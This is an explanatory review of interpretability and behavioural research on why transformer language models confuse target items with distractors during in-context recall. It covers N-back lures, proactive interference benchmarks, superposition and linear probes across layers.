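# Tracking relevant and irrelevant content across transformer layers during recall

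## What a transformer holds when it recalls an item

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that take text as input and compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The input text is the model's *context*. Many everyday uses of a model depend on recalling an item from the context, such as a number from a list or the current address of someone who has moved twice during a conversation. When recall fails, the right item is still in the context, along with others that the model could confuse with it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have tried to track both the right item and the others through the model to find where the error arises.

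Recall errors in transformers are odd because a transformer has direct access at every step to every earlier *token* (a word, a piece of a word or a single character), whereas a person who forgets the third digit of a phone number has lost it. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a two-layer transformer can learn to solve their memory tasks perfectly, yet a varied set of models with ordinary training on general text gets worse as the number of items to track grows.

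Capable models, though, can hold a short list without difficulty. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to fifty people and nine models, from open models with 8 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every model repeated lists of up to twenty digits without a mistake, while the people averaged 6.88 digits. The models also scored close to perfect on the other nine tasks. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* still gives a reason to study working memory in models. The context stores the input, but items could interfere with one another while the model manipulates them. Most research on models' internals uses smaller open models, because researchers need access to the internal vectors and enough errors to study.

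Recall from context also differs from recall of facts. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball", its input says nothing about basketball. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, uses this example to explain how a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can hold the association, so that a pattern for the name triggers a pattern for the sport. In a list-recall task, the weights cannot supply the answer because the experimenter draws the list at random. The two kinds of recall may still share machinery, as *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* reports that some influential components contribute to both at once.

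### From tokens to scores

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each token position, with every layer reading from it and adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Within a layer, *attention heads* move information between positions, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) then processes each position separately.

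An attention head first computes a score for every position *j* up to the current position *i*. It multiplies the residual vector at *i* by a learned matrix to get a "query" vector *q*, multiplies the one at *j* by another learned matrix to get a "key" vector *k*, and takes the dot product of the two, which is large when they point the same way. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

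weight on *j* = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / (sum of the same expression over all positions up to *i*)

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in the head's query and key vectors. The head passes the content of each position through two more learned matrices, takes the weighted average of the results, and adds it to the residual stream at *i*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

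Suppose three positions have scores of 3, 2 and 0 after division by √*d*. Softmax turns these into weights of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The head's output is mostly the content of the top-scoring position, with about a quarter of the second position's content mixed in. Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so every position contributes at least a little.

If *h*(*l*) is the residual vector that enters a layer at some position, the vector that leaves it is

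*h*(*l*+1) = *h*(*l*) + attention + MLP

where the MLP reads the stream after the attention heads have added their part. (Current models also rescale the vector before each part reads it, which complicates the algebra slightly.) Nothing in this rule overwrites the old vector. Information stays in the stream, as Elhage and colleagues point out, unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do just that. This matters a good deal for recall. If a head copies part of an unwanted item into the stream at layer 5, that content is still there at layer 20 unless some component in between has cancelled it. And since all layers share one stream, a researcher can look for the same direction at many depths, an advantage that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) also draws on.

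After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. These columns are the *readout weights*. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the final vector with that token's column. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives this formula for a small model. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split a prediction into contributions from the original token vector, each head and each MLP. An unwanted item that reaches the final vector therefore adds its own term, large or small, to the score.

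### The N-back task

The experiments that follow items through the layers rely heavily on a task from psychology, the N-back task, which dates from 1958. People see a stream of letters and say, for each one, whether it matches the letter N positions earlier. Here is a short 2-back sequence:

| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | none | no match |
| 2 | k | none | no match |
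| 3 | t | t | match |
| 4 | r | k | no match |
| 5 | s | t | no match |
| 6 | d | r | no match |
| 7 | r | s | no match |
| 8 | g | d | no match |
| 9 | g | r | no match |

At position 7 the current letter, or *query*, is "r". The *target* is the earlier item that the question requires, which is the "s" at position 5. Every other earlier letter is a *distractor*. A distractor that repeats the query at the wrong distance is a *lure*. The "r" at position 4 is a lure because it is three places back instead of two, and a system that registered only that an "r" had appeared recently would wrongly answer "match". The query at position 9 also has a lure, one place back.

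Psychologists include lures on purpose. *The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance* describes a 2-back test with sixteen matches, sixteen ordinary non-matches and sixteen lures, so that nobody could do well on familiarity alone. Lures typically make people slower and less accurate, according to *Does Extreme Language Control Training Improve Cognitive Control?*, a comparison of interpreters with language teachers and monolinguals. To reject a lure, a person has to remember both the letter and where it appeared in the sequence.

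*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) adapted the task for language models. Each sequence has 24 letters, drawn from 20 consonants, and includes four lures. The prompt opens with a one-sentence instruction and three solved sequences. The test sequence follows, one letter to a line, with "m" after the letter for a match and "-" for no match. The prompt always shows the correct answers to earlier letters, so one mistake cannot cause the next.

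What a researcher should look for in the final vector depends on the form of the answer. In another task from Wang and colleagues, the model reads that Alice lives in New York, later reads that she has moved to Boston, and has to say where she lives. Here the answer is the item itself. If "New York" content remains in the final vector, it can directly raise the score of "New York", and the readout weights that matter are the columns for the two cities. *Unable to Forget* (2025) uses the same type of task, in which a key's value changes many times and the model has to give the latest one.

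In N-back no letter is a possible answer. The model chooses between "m" and "-", and the relevant readout weights are the difference between the columns for those two tokens. Call that difference *w*. Both probabilities come from the same softmax and share a denominator, which cancels, leaving

log P(m) − log P(-) = *w* · *h*

with *h* the final vector after any rescaling. Gong records this quantity at each letter and turns it into a yes or no with a threshold, which he sets on 200 sequences and then applies unchanged to 1,000 others. The vector *h* could hold a great deal of "r" content without any effect on the decision, so long as that content lay at right angles to *w*. It does harm to the extent that it points toward the wrong answer. A distractor's letter can also do harm earlier on, if it disturbs the comparison between query and target before the result ever reaches the readout.

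### Measuring sensitivity

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of N-back performance, because most letters are non-matches. Suppose a quarter of the letters are matches, and a model says "match" at random 5% of the time. It will be right on 72.5% of letters while telling matches from non-matches not at all. Researchers therefore borrow a measure from signal detection theory, *sensitivity* or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). *Changes in global and regional modularity associated with increasing working memory load* gives the formula for N-back:

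d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that get the answer "match", and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that get it. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.80) is about 0.84 and *z*(0.20) is about −0.84. A model with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 thus has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. The random model has equal rates of 0.05 and a d′ of 0. (Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite values, so researchers adjust them slightly first.)

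Under the usual assumptions, d′ is the distance between the average response to matches and the average response to non-matches, in units of their spread. It does not depend on how readily someone says "match". A more cautious responder, with a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, gets 1.64, almost the same as before.

d′ can hide the source of the false alarms. If a model sees twenty non-matches, four of them lures, and accepts 80% of the lures but only 5% of the others, it makes an average of 3.2 + 0.8 = 4 false alarms, which is the rate of 0.20 from the example above. A model that accepted one non-match in five regardless of type would have the same d′ but a quite different problem. Gong therefore also reports false alarms on lures separately from the rest.

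### Superposition

An unwanted item can disturb a wanted one only if their representations overlap somehow. One well-studied source of overlap is *superposition*. Interpretability researchers generally think of a *feature*, a property such as "this letter is r", as a direction in the model's vector space. A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly.

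In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. So when one feature is fully active, a readout along an absent neighbour's direction gives a false reading of 0.31, called *interference*. A nonlinear step in the toy networks filters out much of this interference, and if features are rare enough, the benefit of representing more of them outweighs what remains. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same trade-off using a table of every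 feature's reading on every other, where the off-diagonal entries measure interference and become substantial as more features share the space.

Lists are an awkward case for overlapping features because a recall task involves several items at once by design. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) separates *alternating* interference, where one feature is present and the network must avoid reading the other as present too, from *simultaneous* interference, where both are present and the network must register each at its proper strength. Toy networks tolerate the alternating kind and seem to avoid overlap between features that often occur together.

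A shortage of dimensions may not be the problem, however. The narrowest residual stream among Gong's models has 512 dimensions, enough to represent twenty letters without overlap. Keeping track of each letter's position may be harder than storing the letters. If "r" has much the same direction whether it came two or three places back, a vector containing "r", "s" and "d" carries little information about their order unless something else in it links each letter to its position. Xiong and colleagues describe the items in their models as "entangled", and their paper appeared at the COLM 2026 conference under a new title, *In-context superposition*. "Superposition" has a broader meaning there than in the toy networks, because the overlap is between items from one context and need not come from having too few dimensions.

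### Two accounts of the failure

To recall a target from context, a model must at least attend to the target and then use the information it retrieves. Researchers have proposed a failure at each of these steps as an explanation for N-back errors.

On the *precision account*, attention is not focused sharply enough on the target. Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, suggested that the attention mechanism might limit working memory capacity, and tested this by training small transformers on N-back. Under softmax, positions compete for a fixed total of weight. The items just before and after the target are one step away from it, so if the model codes position coarsely, they get scores nearly as high as the target's and take a good part of the weight, as the runner-up did with its 26% in the example above. The model would then give a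 false alarm on a lure because it had read the wrong letter.

This account predicts that attention will be off target on error trials and that sharpening it will improve recall. A researcher can test the second prediction by dividing a head's scores by a number between zero and one before the softmax. For example, dividing the scores 3, 2 and 0 by one half gives 6, 4 and 0, which raises the top position's weight from 70.5% to 88%.

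On the *interference account*, which Xiong and colleagues favour, the model can attend to the target and still answer wrongly. Many heads across many layers write to the residual stream at the query's position, together adding letters from distractors as well as the target, and the decision depends on the sum. If this is right, the heads that fetch the target should attend to it even when the model errs. The residual stream on those trials should also contain the information needed for the correct answer, which a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the internal vectors) could detect. Removing distractor content from the stream should improve performance more than sharpening attention does.

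In both accounts, the error begins when some head puts weight on something other than the target, because attention is the only way distractor content can reach the query's position. The accounts differ on whether the heads that retrieve the item fail to attend to the target, or attend to it while content from elsewhere interferes with the result. Testing this requires first identifying those heads.

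Behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both predict errors on lures close to the target. Average attention patterns do not distinguish them either. Gong notes that both accounts predict a head whose attention peaks at the target, with some weight on the neighbours. An average over all trials also does not show where attention went on the trials the model got wrong.

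## Behavioural tests of interference from irrelevant items

All fifteen models that Gong tested on N-back got worse as N grew. They were seven Pythia, four GPT-2 and four Qwen2.5 models, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The table gives d′ for five of them and the share of non-matches that each wrongly accepted in 2-back.

| Model | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 6 | Lures accepted, N = 2 | Other non-matches accepted, N = 2 |
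|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1.25 | 1.52 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 2.15 | 2.08 | 0.87 | −0.02 | 96% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.19 | 1.93 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 64% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.17 | 1.53 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.28 | 2.42 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 63% | 1% |
| Median of all fifteen | 2.57 | 1.93 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 79% | 4% |

Model size helps a lot in 1-back and much less at higher N. The largest model has much higher sensitivity than the rest in 1-back but loses almost three quarters of it by N = 6. Larger models don't always do better than smaller ones in the same family. In 2-back, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 2.18 and the 7-billion-parameter one only 1.53.

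The lure figures here are for letters one place nearer or farther than the target. The 79% rate is close to the rate for true matches, which has a median of about 88% at N = 2 in the fourteen models for which Gong lists it. So the models usually detect that a letter has appeared recently, but they are poor at telling whether it appeared exactly two places back.

People also mistake lures for matches, but much less than models do. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of thirteen psychological tasks to 54 open models and compared the answers with published human data. In the 2-back task, people's acceptance rate was 36.7 percentage points higher for true matches than for lures, compared with 4.8 points for the models. The models also accepted 32.8% of ordinary non-matches, against 7.1% for people and 4% in Gong's experiment. Differences in method probably explain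 much of the gap between the two studies. Gong's threshold corrects for a general bias toward answering "match", and his prompts contain no mistakes. Hou and colleagues did not correct the models' answers for this bias, and they left earlier answers, including mistakes, in the context. The two studies agree on the comparison between matches and lures, which matters most for interference.

Besides the decline with load, Xiong and colleagues found that recency and the statistics of the stimuli bias models' answers, as they do people's. Models with a larger working memory capacity also did better on standard benchmarks. Working memory and general intelligence are similarly correlated in people, but the correlation in models is weak evidence about mechanism, because a better-trained model may simply do better on both kinds of test.

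### Recalling a value after many updates

N-back is an artificial task, and a model may rarely see anything like it in training. Keeping track of a changing value is much more ordinary. In *Unable to Forget*, Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun built a test of this called PI-LLM. The name comes from *proactive interference*, the psychologists' term for old information getting in the way of recalling newer information. The model reads a stream of pairs such as "landform: moraine", in which 46 keys each receive between 3 and 400 values. Updates to different keys alternate at random. At the end, the model must give the latest value of every key.

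Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates per key, so it dropped by about as many percentage points between 10 and 20 updates as between 100 and 200. It fell more slowly in larger models. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the final one. As updates increased, wrong answers came from further back, and with the most updates, models increasingly gave the earliest values or values that had never appeared.

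More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the stream fixed and varied only how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two keys and below 5% with all 46, so length alone can't explain the failures. But the number of old values in the context also stayed fixed, so this result is more direct evidence for the effect of a heavier task than for the effect of more distractors.

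Telling the models to ignore old values helped little. An instruction to forget all previous updates to a key, inserted late in the stream, raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates per key, and errors then clustered around the instruction's position. In another version, models correctly stated that the answer was at the end but were no better at giving it. Models that reasoned in writing did no better than their ordinary counterparts in three of four pairs.

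One method that did work was Wang and Sun's insertion of a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values, the assistant answers, and the user then announces a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. Models can apparently ignore old values if the text looks like a finished task, even though simply asking them to has little effect. All of these tests ended in May 2025, so they don't cover the latest models.

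Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used nearly the same streams on 39 models but asked for either the first value of each key or the latest. Average accuracy on the latest value dropped from 94% with three values per key to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% with 50 values per key, and fell to about 25% with 300. All 39 models did better on the first value, whereas people in comparable experiments usually find the newer one easier.

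The size of the difference varies widely between models. Chattaraj and Raj condense each model's results into a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest ones, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. If the points are joined with straight lines, a model would score 22.0 by answering perfectly at three values per key and getting nothing right from ten upward. OpenAI's o4-mini also scored 22.0. Such a sudden drop may have more to do with how these models handled the test than with a gradual build-up of interference.

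The two studies disagree about the effect of model size. In *Unable to Forget*, size class and context length together explained 26% of the variation among thirty open models, with size class accounting for nearly all of that. Chattaraj and Raj found that the number of parameters explained 49% of the variation for first values but only 6% for latest values, which was not statistically significant. Many of their parameter counts are guesses (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are all listed at 2.5 trillion), so I would give the second result little weight if it were not for the larger sample.

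In 56% of the errors on latest values, the model gave an older value of the right key, and in 42% it gave no value. Only 0.2% were invented values, so the hallucinations that Wang and Sun saw at high loads did not recur. The bias toward early values contrasts with the recency bias that Xiong and colleagues report, which suggests that the items most likely to intrude depend on the task.

### Whether the models understand the task

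A person who did 1-back when told to do 2-back would score badly even with a good memory. Hu and Lewis (2025) argue in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* that language models get some of their poor N-back results in the same way, by doing the wrong task. They were responding to an earlier claim that GPT-3.5 has a working memory capacity of about three items, similar to a person's.

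Hu and Lewis had models name the earlier letter before judging whether it matched, as in "k and a are different", which shows what rule a model is following. All eight models were perfect at 1-back. In 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time because it almost always named the letter one back, even with worked examples and immediate corrections. Gemma 2 27B named the right letter 57% of the time. It started with the right rule but drifted toward 1-back about halfway through the sequence. It drifted further when Hu and Lewis planted 1-back answers in its history, so its own mistakes probably led to later ones. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time in 2-back and 93% in 3-back.

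The objection is a good one for the weaker models, but it doesn't explain the decline in Llama 3.1 70B. That model clearly identified the task, since it gave the highest probability to the continuation that followed the correct rule at every N from 1 to 9. Its accuracy at naming the letter still fell to 57% in 10-back, or to 72% after it was shown examples of every easier version.

Gong's error-free prompts guard against the kind of drift Gemma showed. He also checked which k-back rule best fitted each model's responses. In 76 of 90 combinations of model and N, it was the rule the model had been given. The 14 exceptions all involved small models at N = 4 or above. Instruction-tuned Qwen models showed the same decline in a conversational format with one letter per turn.

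However, this check compares only exact k-back rules. If a model answered "match" to any letter from the last few positions, it would not be following any of these rules, but the correct N could still fit best. This looser rule fairly describes what many of the models do in 2-back, where they accept lures almost as often as matches. The answers alone don't show whether a model does this because it misunderstood the question or can't do any better. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that take images, where accuracy scores hid strategies that kept relying on recent items.

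### Long digit spans and poor N-back scores

Models score far higher than people on other memory tests. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on five working-memory tasks. The models repeated 50 digits in order with at least 99% accuracy, while people typically manage about seven digits. The models also beat human norms on two tasks that require remembering items while judging equations or sentences. N-back was the exception, with models scoring 68% to 89% on 2-back and people about 91%. Even those figures may overstate the models' ability, because a model that always answered "no match" would score 67% on sequences like Hu and Lewis's, where 8 of 24 letters are matches.

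Models find it much harder to recall digits in reverse. The same six models recalled 50 digits almost perfectly in forward order, but scored between 0% and 83% on 15 digits in reverse. Most people can reverse only about five. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* also reports almost perfect forward recall and very poor backward recall in fifteen frontier models. Their backward scores correlated with performance on two tests of abstract reasoning, Raven's Progressive Matrices and ARC-AGI-1. Hou and colleagues tested a broader set of models, which did worse than people even on short backward lists, scoring 61% against 96% for three digits.

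These results fit with the N-back declines if the difficulty lies in selecting an item rather than storing it. A model can repeat a list in order by finding the digit it has just produced and copying the next one, which transformers do very well. Reversing the list requires finding the previous digit, and N-back requires finding the letter at an exact distance, with similar letters on both sides. A model can therefore exceed human norms for storage and still confuse the items it has stored.

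Interference also appears in the flanker task, which places almost no demand on memory. The subject responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for the opposite response, de Langis and colleagues found that models were right only 40% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 93% to 96% for people. Written reasoning did help here. A reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 91%, compared with 47% for the ordinary version.

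### Why one wrong answer has two explanations

PI-LLM doesn't separate the precision and interference accounts any better than lure errors do. If a model gives a key's second-to-last value, an attention head may have fetched that value, or the head may have fetched the latest value correctly and content from the earlier one outweighed it. More updates would make both failures more likely, so the decline with load doesn't help to choose between them. The fact that most wrong answers are real values from the stream doesn't help either.

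Hu and Lewis's format, in which the model names the letter it is comparing, does not get around this problem. The model computes the named letter from its final vector, so distractor content can corrupt it just as it can corrupt a choice between "match" and "no match". Hu and Lewis found that a model that named the right letter almost always gave the right judgement, but this does not establish that the errors come from fetching.

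Chattaraj and Raj suggest that recall of first values fails because representations overlap, and recall of latest values fails because attention selects the wrong item. They acknowledge the same limit, that behaviour alone can't rule out a single mechanism behind both failures. Psychologists studying people have long had this problem, since they can rarely observe retrieval separately from the decision that follows.

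## Linear probes for items and their positions at each layer

Behaviour can't show whether the vector behind a wrong answer contained the information needed for the right one. Researchers check this with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that they train on the internal vectors. For a yes-or-no property, a probe takes a residual vector *h* and computes

P(yes) = σ(*v*·*h* + *b*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the vector *v* and the number *b*, and leaves the language model alone.

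The probe is linear because a large classifier might compute the property from other information in *h*, which would make its success weak evidence about the model. Attention heads, MLPs and the unembedding also start by taking dot products with the residual stream, after rescaling it. If a linear probe can find a property, a single linear unit later in the model could read it too, as Gong notes.

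### Training a probe for each layer

The researcher first chooses a token position and a set of layers. Gong reads the stream at the query letter, where the model predicts "m" or "-", at nine depths from the input to the last layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) probe every layer of four models for the difficulty level of exam-style questions. They use the last token of each question because no earlier token can attend to the whole text.

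The probe also needs a label to predict. For item identity, the label could be which of the 20 consonants appeared two places back, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. For item position, it could be how many places back the last "r" was. Gong keeps only queries that repeat an earlier letter, and his probe has to tell matches, where the repeat is exactly N back, from lures, where it is at a lure distance. Leaving out ordinary non-matches matters a lot, because a probe could otherwise score well just by detecting that the query letter had appeared recently, which the models can already do.

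Before fitting, the researcher standardises each dimension of *h* by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The fitting method, logistic regression, then chooses *v* and *b* to minimise

−(sum of log P(correct label) over the training examples) + λ‖*v*‖²

The second term is an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small. Without standardisation, it would penalise dimensions with small values more, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. Some penalty is necessary because a linear classifier with more dimensions than examples can fit almost any labelling of its training data perfectly, including a random one. Raimondi and Gabbrielli had 1,128 questions and vectors with up to 4,096 dimensions.

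For the same reason, a probe should be judged only on new examples. Gong divides his data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until each part has been the test set. He keeps all the letters from one sequence in the same part because two queries from one sequence share much of their context. If one were in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe could score better by recognising the sequence.

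The last step is to score the test examples and plot the AUC against depth. The AUC is the probability that a random match scores higher than a random lure. If two matches score 2.0 and 0.5 and two lures score 1.0 and −1.0, the match scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC doesn't require a threshold, so Gong can also compute it for the model itself, using its preference for "m" over "-" as the score. Since each depth has its own probe, a flat stretch of the curve means the property stays readable, though the direction that carries it may change from layer to layer.

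### Which token the probe reads

The conclusion drawn from a probe can depend on the token position chosen. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as a request to describe an arctic environment, followed by an instruction not to mention white bears. They trained probes for 17 concepts on sentences that did or did not evoke each concept, then applied them to the prompts in three ways. The table shows how much higher the probe's output was with the "do not mention" instruction than when the prompt did not mention the concept.

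| Where the probe reads | Largest difference | Layer | What happens in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.278 | 3 | Shrinks |
| Average of all tokens | 0.632 | 1 | Stays high in nearly all of them |
| Tokens tied to the concept | 0.810 | 4 | Still 0.588 at layer 32 |

The probe results at the last token suggest that the model soon drops the forbidden concept, while the average over all tokens suggests that it never does. Both results are accurate because they cover different positions. The words "white bear" are in the prompt, so their own position contains the concept whatever the model does with it, and an average that includes that position will contain some of it as well. At layer 0, before attention has moved anything between positions, the probe on the concept's tokens gave 0.802 whether the instruction was to mention the concept or to avoid it, because at that depth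 it detects only the words in the prompt.

The last token is more informative about what the model does, because content from earlier words can reach it only through attention. The same is true in N-back tasks. A probe at the position of an old "r" will probably find "r" at every layer, but this isn't evidence that the "r" interferes with anything. The input vector at the query's position holds only the query letter, so information about earlier letters there is a sign that the model has retrieved it.

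### Telling matches from lures

Gong's probes can nearly always use the vectors at the query's position to distinguish a letter that appeared exactly N places back from one that appeared at the wrong distance, while the models' answers barely distinguish the two. At the best of the nine depths, the probes' median AUC across his fifteen models was 1.00 in 2-back and 0.98 in 3-back, compared with 0.63 and 0.58 for the models' own preference between "m" and "-". At the input, the probes were necessarily at chance in every model.

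Gong also counted how often the probe classified a lure correctly when the model had just accepted it. The next table has these figures for six of the models.

| Model | Model's own AUC, N = 2 / N = 3 | Probe's AUC, N = 2 / N = 3 | Accepted lures that the probe calls lures, N = 2 / N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 75% / 61% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 100% / 98% |
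| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.97 / 0.84 | 84% / 53% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.60 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 92% / 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 98% / 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.81 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 100% / 95% |
| Median of all fifteen | 0.63 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 95% / 86% |

The last column, which covers trials on which the model failed, adds less to the AUCs than it seems to. Models accept most lures next to the target in 2-back, so a probe that separates nearly all lures from matches will also get most of the accepted lures right. The percentage also has no fixed chance level, since a probe that labeled every trial a lure would score 100%.

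Probe results in 3-back are weaker for the four GPT-2 models, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.89, and the probes correctly classify only 53% to 69% of the lures that the models accepted. Gong describes these AUCs as last-layer values and concludes that the models lose part of the information on the way to the output. However, the medians of his per-model results exactly match those he gives for the best depth, so the GPT-2 figures are probably best-depth values too. If so, none of the nine depths in these models has a clean linear record of where the matching letter was, and their 3-back errors may come partly from information that the models never computed properly, rather than information they failed to use.

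For the other models, the gap between probe and answer is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison slightly favors the probes, though, because Gong trained each one only to distinguish matches from lures. The model's single direction *w* for choosing between "m" and "-" also has to separate matches from ordinary non-matches, the larger group. A direction that is ideal for rejecting lures could be poor for the whole task, so some gap would be likely even in a model with a sensible readout.

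The information the probe recovers peaks in middle layers and then fades toward the output. According to Gong, Xiong and colleagues found the same rise and fall for relative position, meaning how far back an item is from the query. The difference between a match and a lure depends on relative position, so the two results support each other.

The cause of the fading is unclear. A later component may cancel the position information, or the information may remain while other content builds up around it, until a linear probe trained on limited examples can no longer detect it. Either way, position information in a middle layer helps only to the extent that a later layer uses it to push the model toward "m" or "-", and the AUC of 0.63 for the model's preference means that later layers do little of this.

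### Whether the probe finds the answer or works it out

A probe with a high score may have learned to produce the labels by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, which they developed for probes of grammar. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) spells out that a word keeps its label in every context. A model has no reason to represent such labels, so the probe should be able to predict them only by learning them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, gives the resulting measure as

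selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tests, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. This is one reason researchers mostly use linear probes.

Selectivity can be misleading because it assumes that a random label can't be in the representation. A vector that identifies a word also identifies any label that always goes with that word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt to get the label from the model itself. The method scored 74.48% on random labels for words, only 19.8 points less than on real parts of speech. This would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

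This problem would be severe in N-back. If a researcher labelled each of the 20 letters "match" or "lure" at random, a linear probe would learn the labels very easily, because the vector at the query identifies the query letter almost by definition. The real probe would then have low selectivity, but this would not be evidence against it.

Researchers who study sequences therefore randomise labels differently. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used three tasks in which a network has to update a running state, such as whether a count is odd or even. The control kept each sequence's series of labels intact but attached it to a different sequence. Control probes did no better than guessing from position alone. On the odd-or-even task, they scored about 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

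Gong reports no control task, but his held-out sequences and the chance result at the input serve much of the same purpose. Memorised labels would not help a probe on new sequences, and if particular letters had tended to appear as lures, the probe would have beaten chance at the input, where the letter is the only information it has.

There is also a mathematical reason to think that the probe isn't making the comparison itself. Suppose the stream at the query contained just the query letter and the letter two back, side by side, and the model had never compared them. A linear probe's score would then be a sum of two parts, *a*(query) + *c*(letter two back). For the letters "r" and "s", the two matching pairs have a total score of

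[*a*(r) + *c*(r)] + [*a*(s) + *c*(s)]

and the two mismatched pairs, r with s and s with r, have a total of

[*a*(r) + *c*(s)] + [*a*(s) + *c*(r)]

These totals are equal, so no threshold can put both matches above both mismatches. Adding more letters to the stream doesn't change this, since the score is still a sum with one term per letter. An AUC close to 1 therefore means the model has already compared the letters and combined the result with distance. Recency alone wouldn't be enough either, because 2-back lures come from both one and three places back, and a score that only rose or fell with distance would put the matches between the two kinds of lure.

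The design doesn't exclude cues that matches or lures share across sequences. For example, if lures tended to come later in a sequence than matches, a probe could use this on new sequences just as well as on old ones. The prompt also includes the correct answers to earlier letters, and the pattern of recent answers might help predict the next. The chance result at the input only partly addresses this concern. GPT-2 adds a code for position to the vector at the input, so a probe there could already have used position. Pythia and Qwen instead introduce position in the attention computation, and in all three families the earlier answers can reach the query only through attention, so a probe at the input could not have used these cues.

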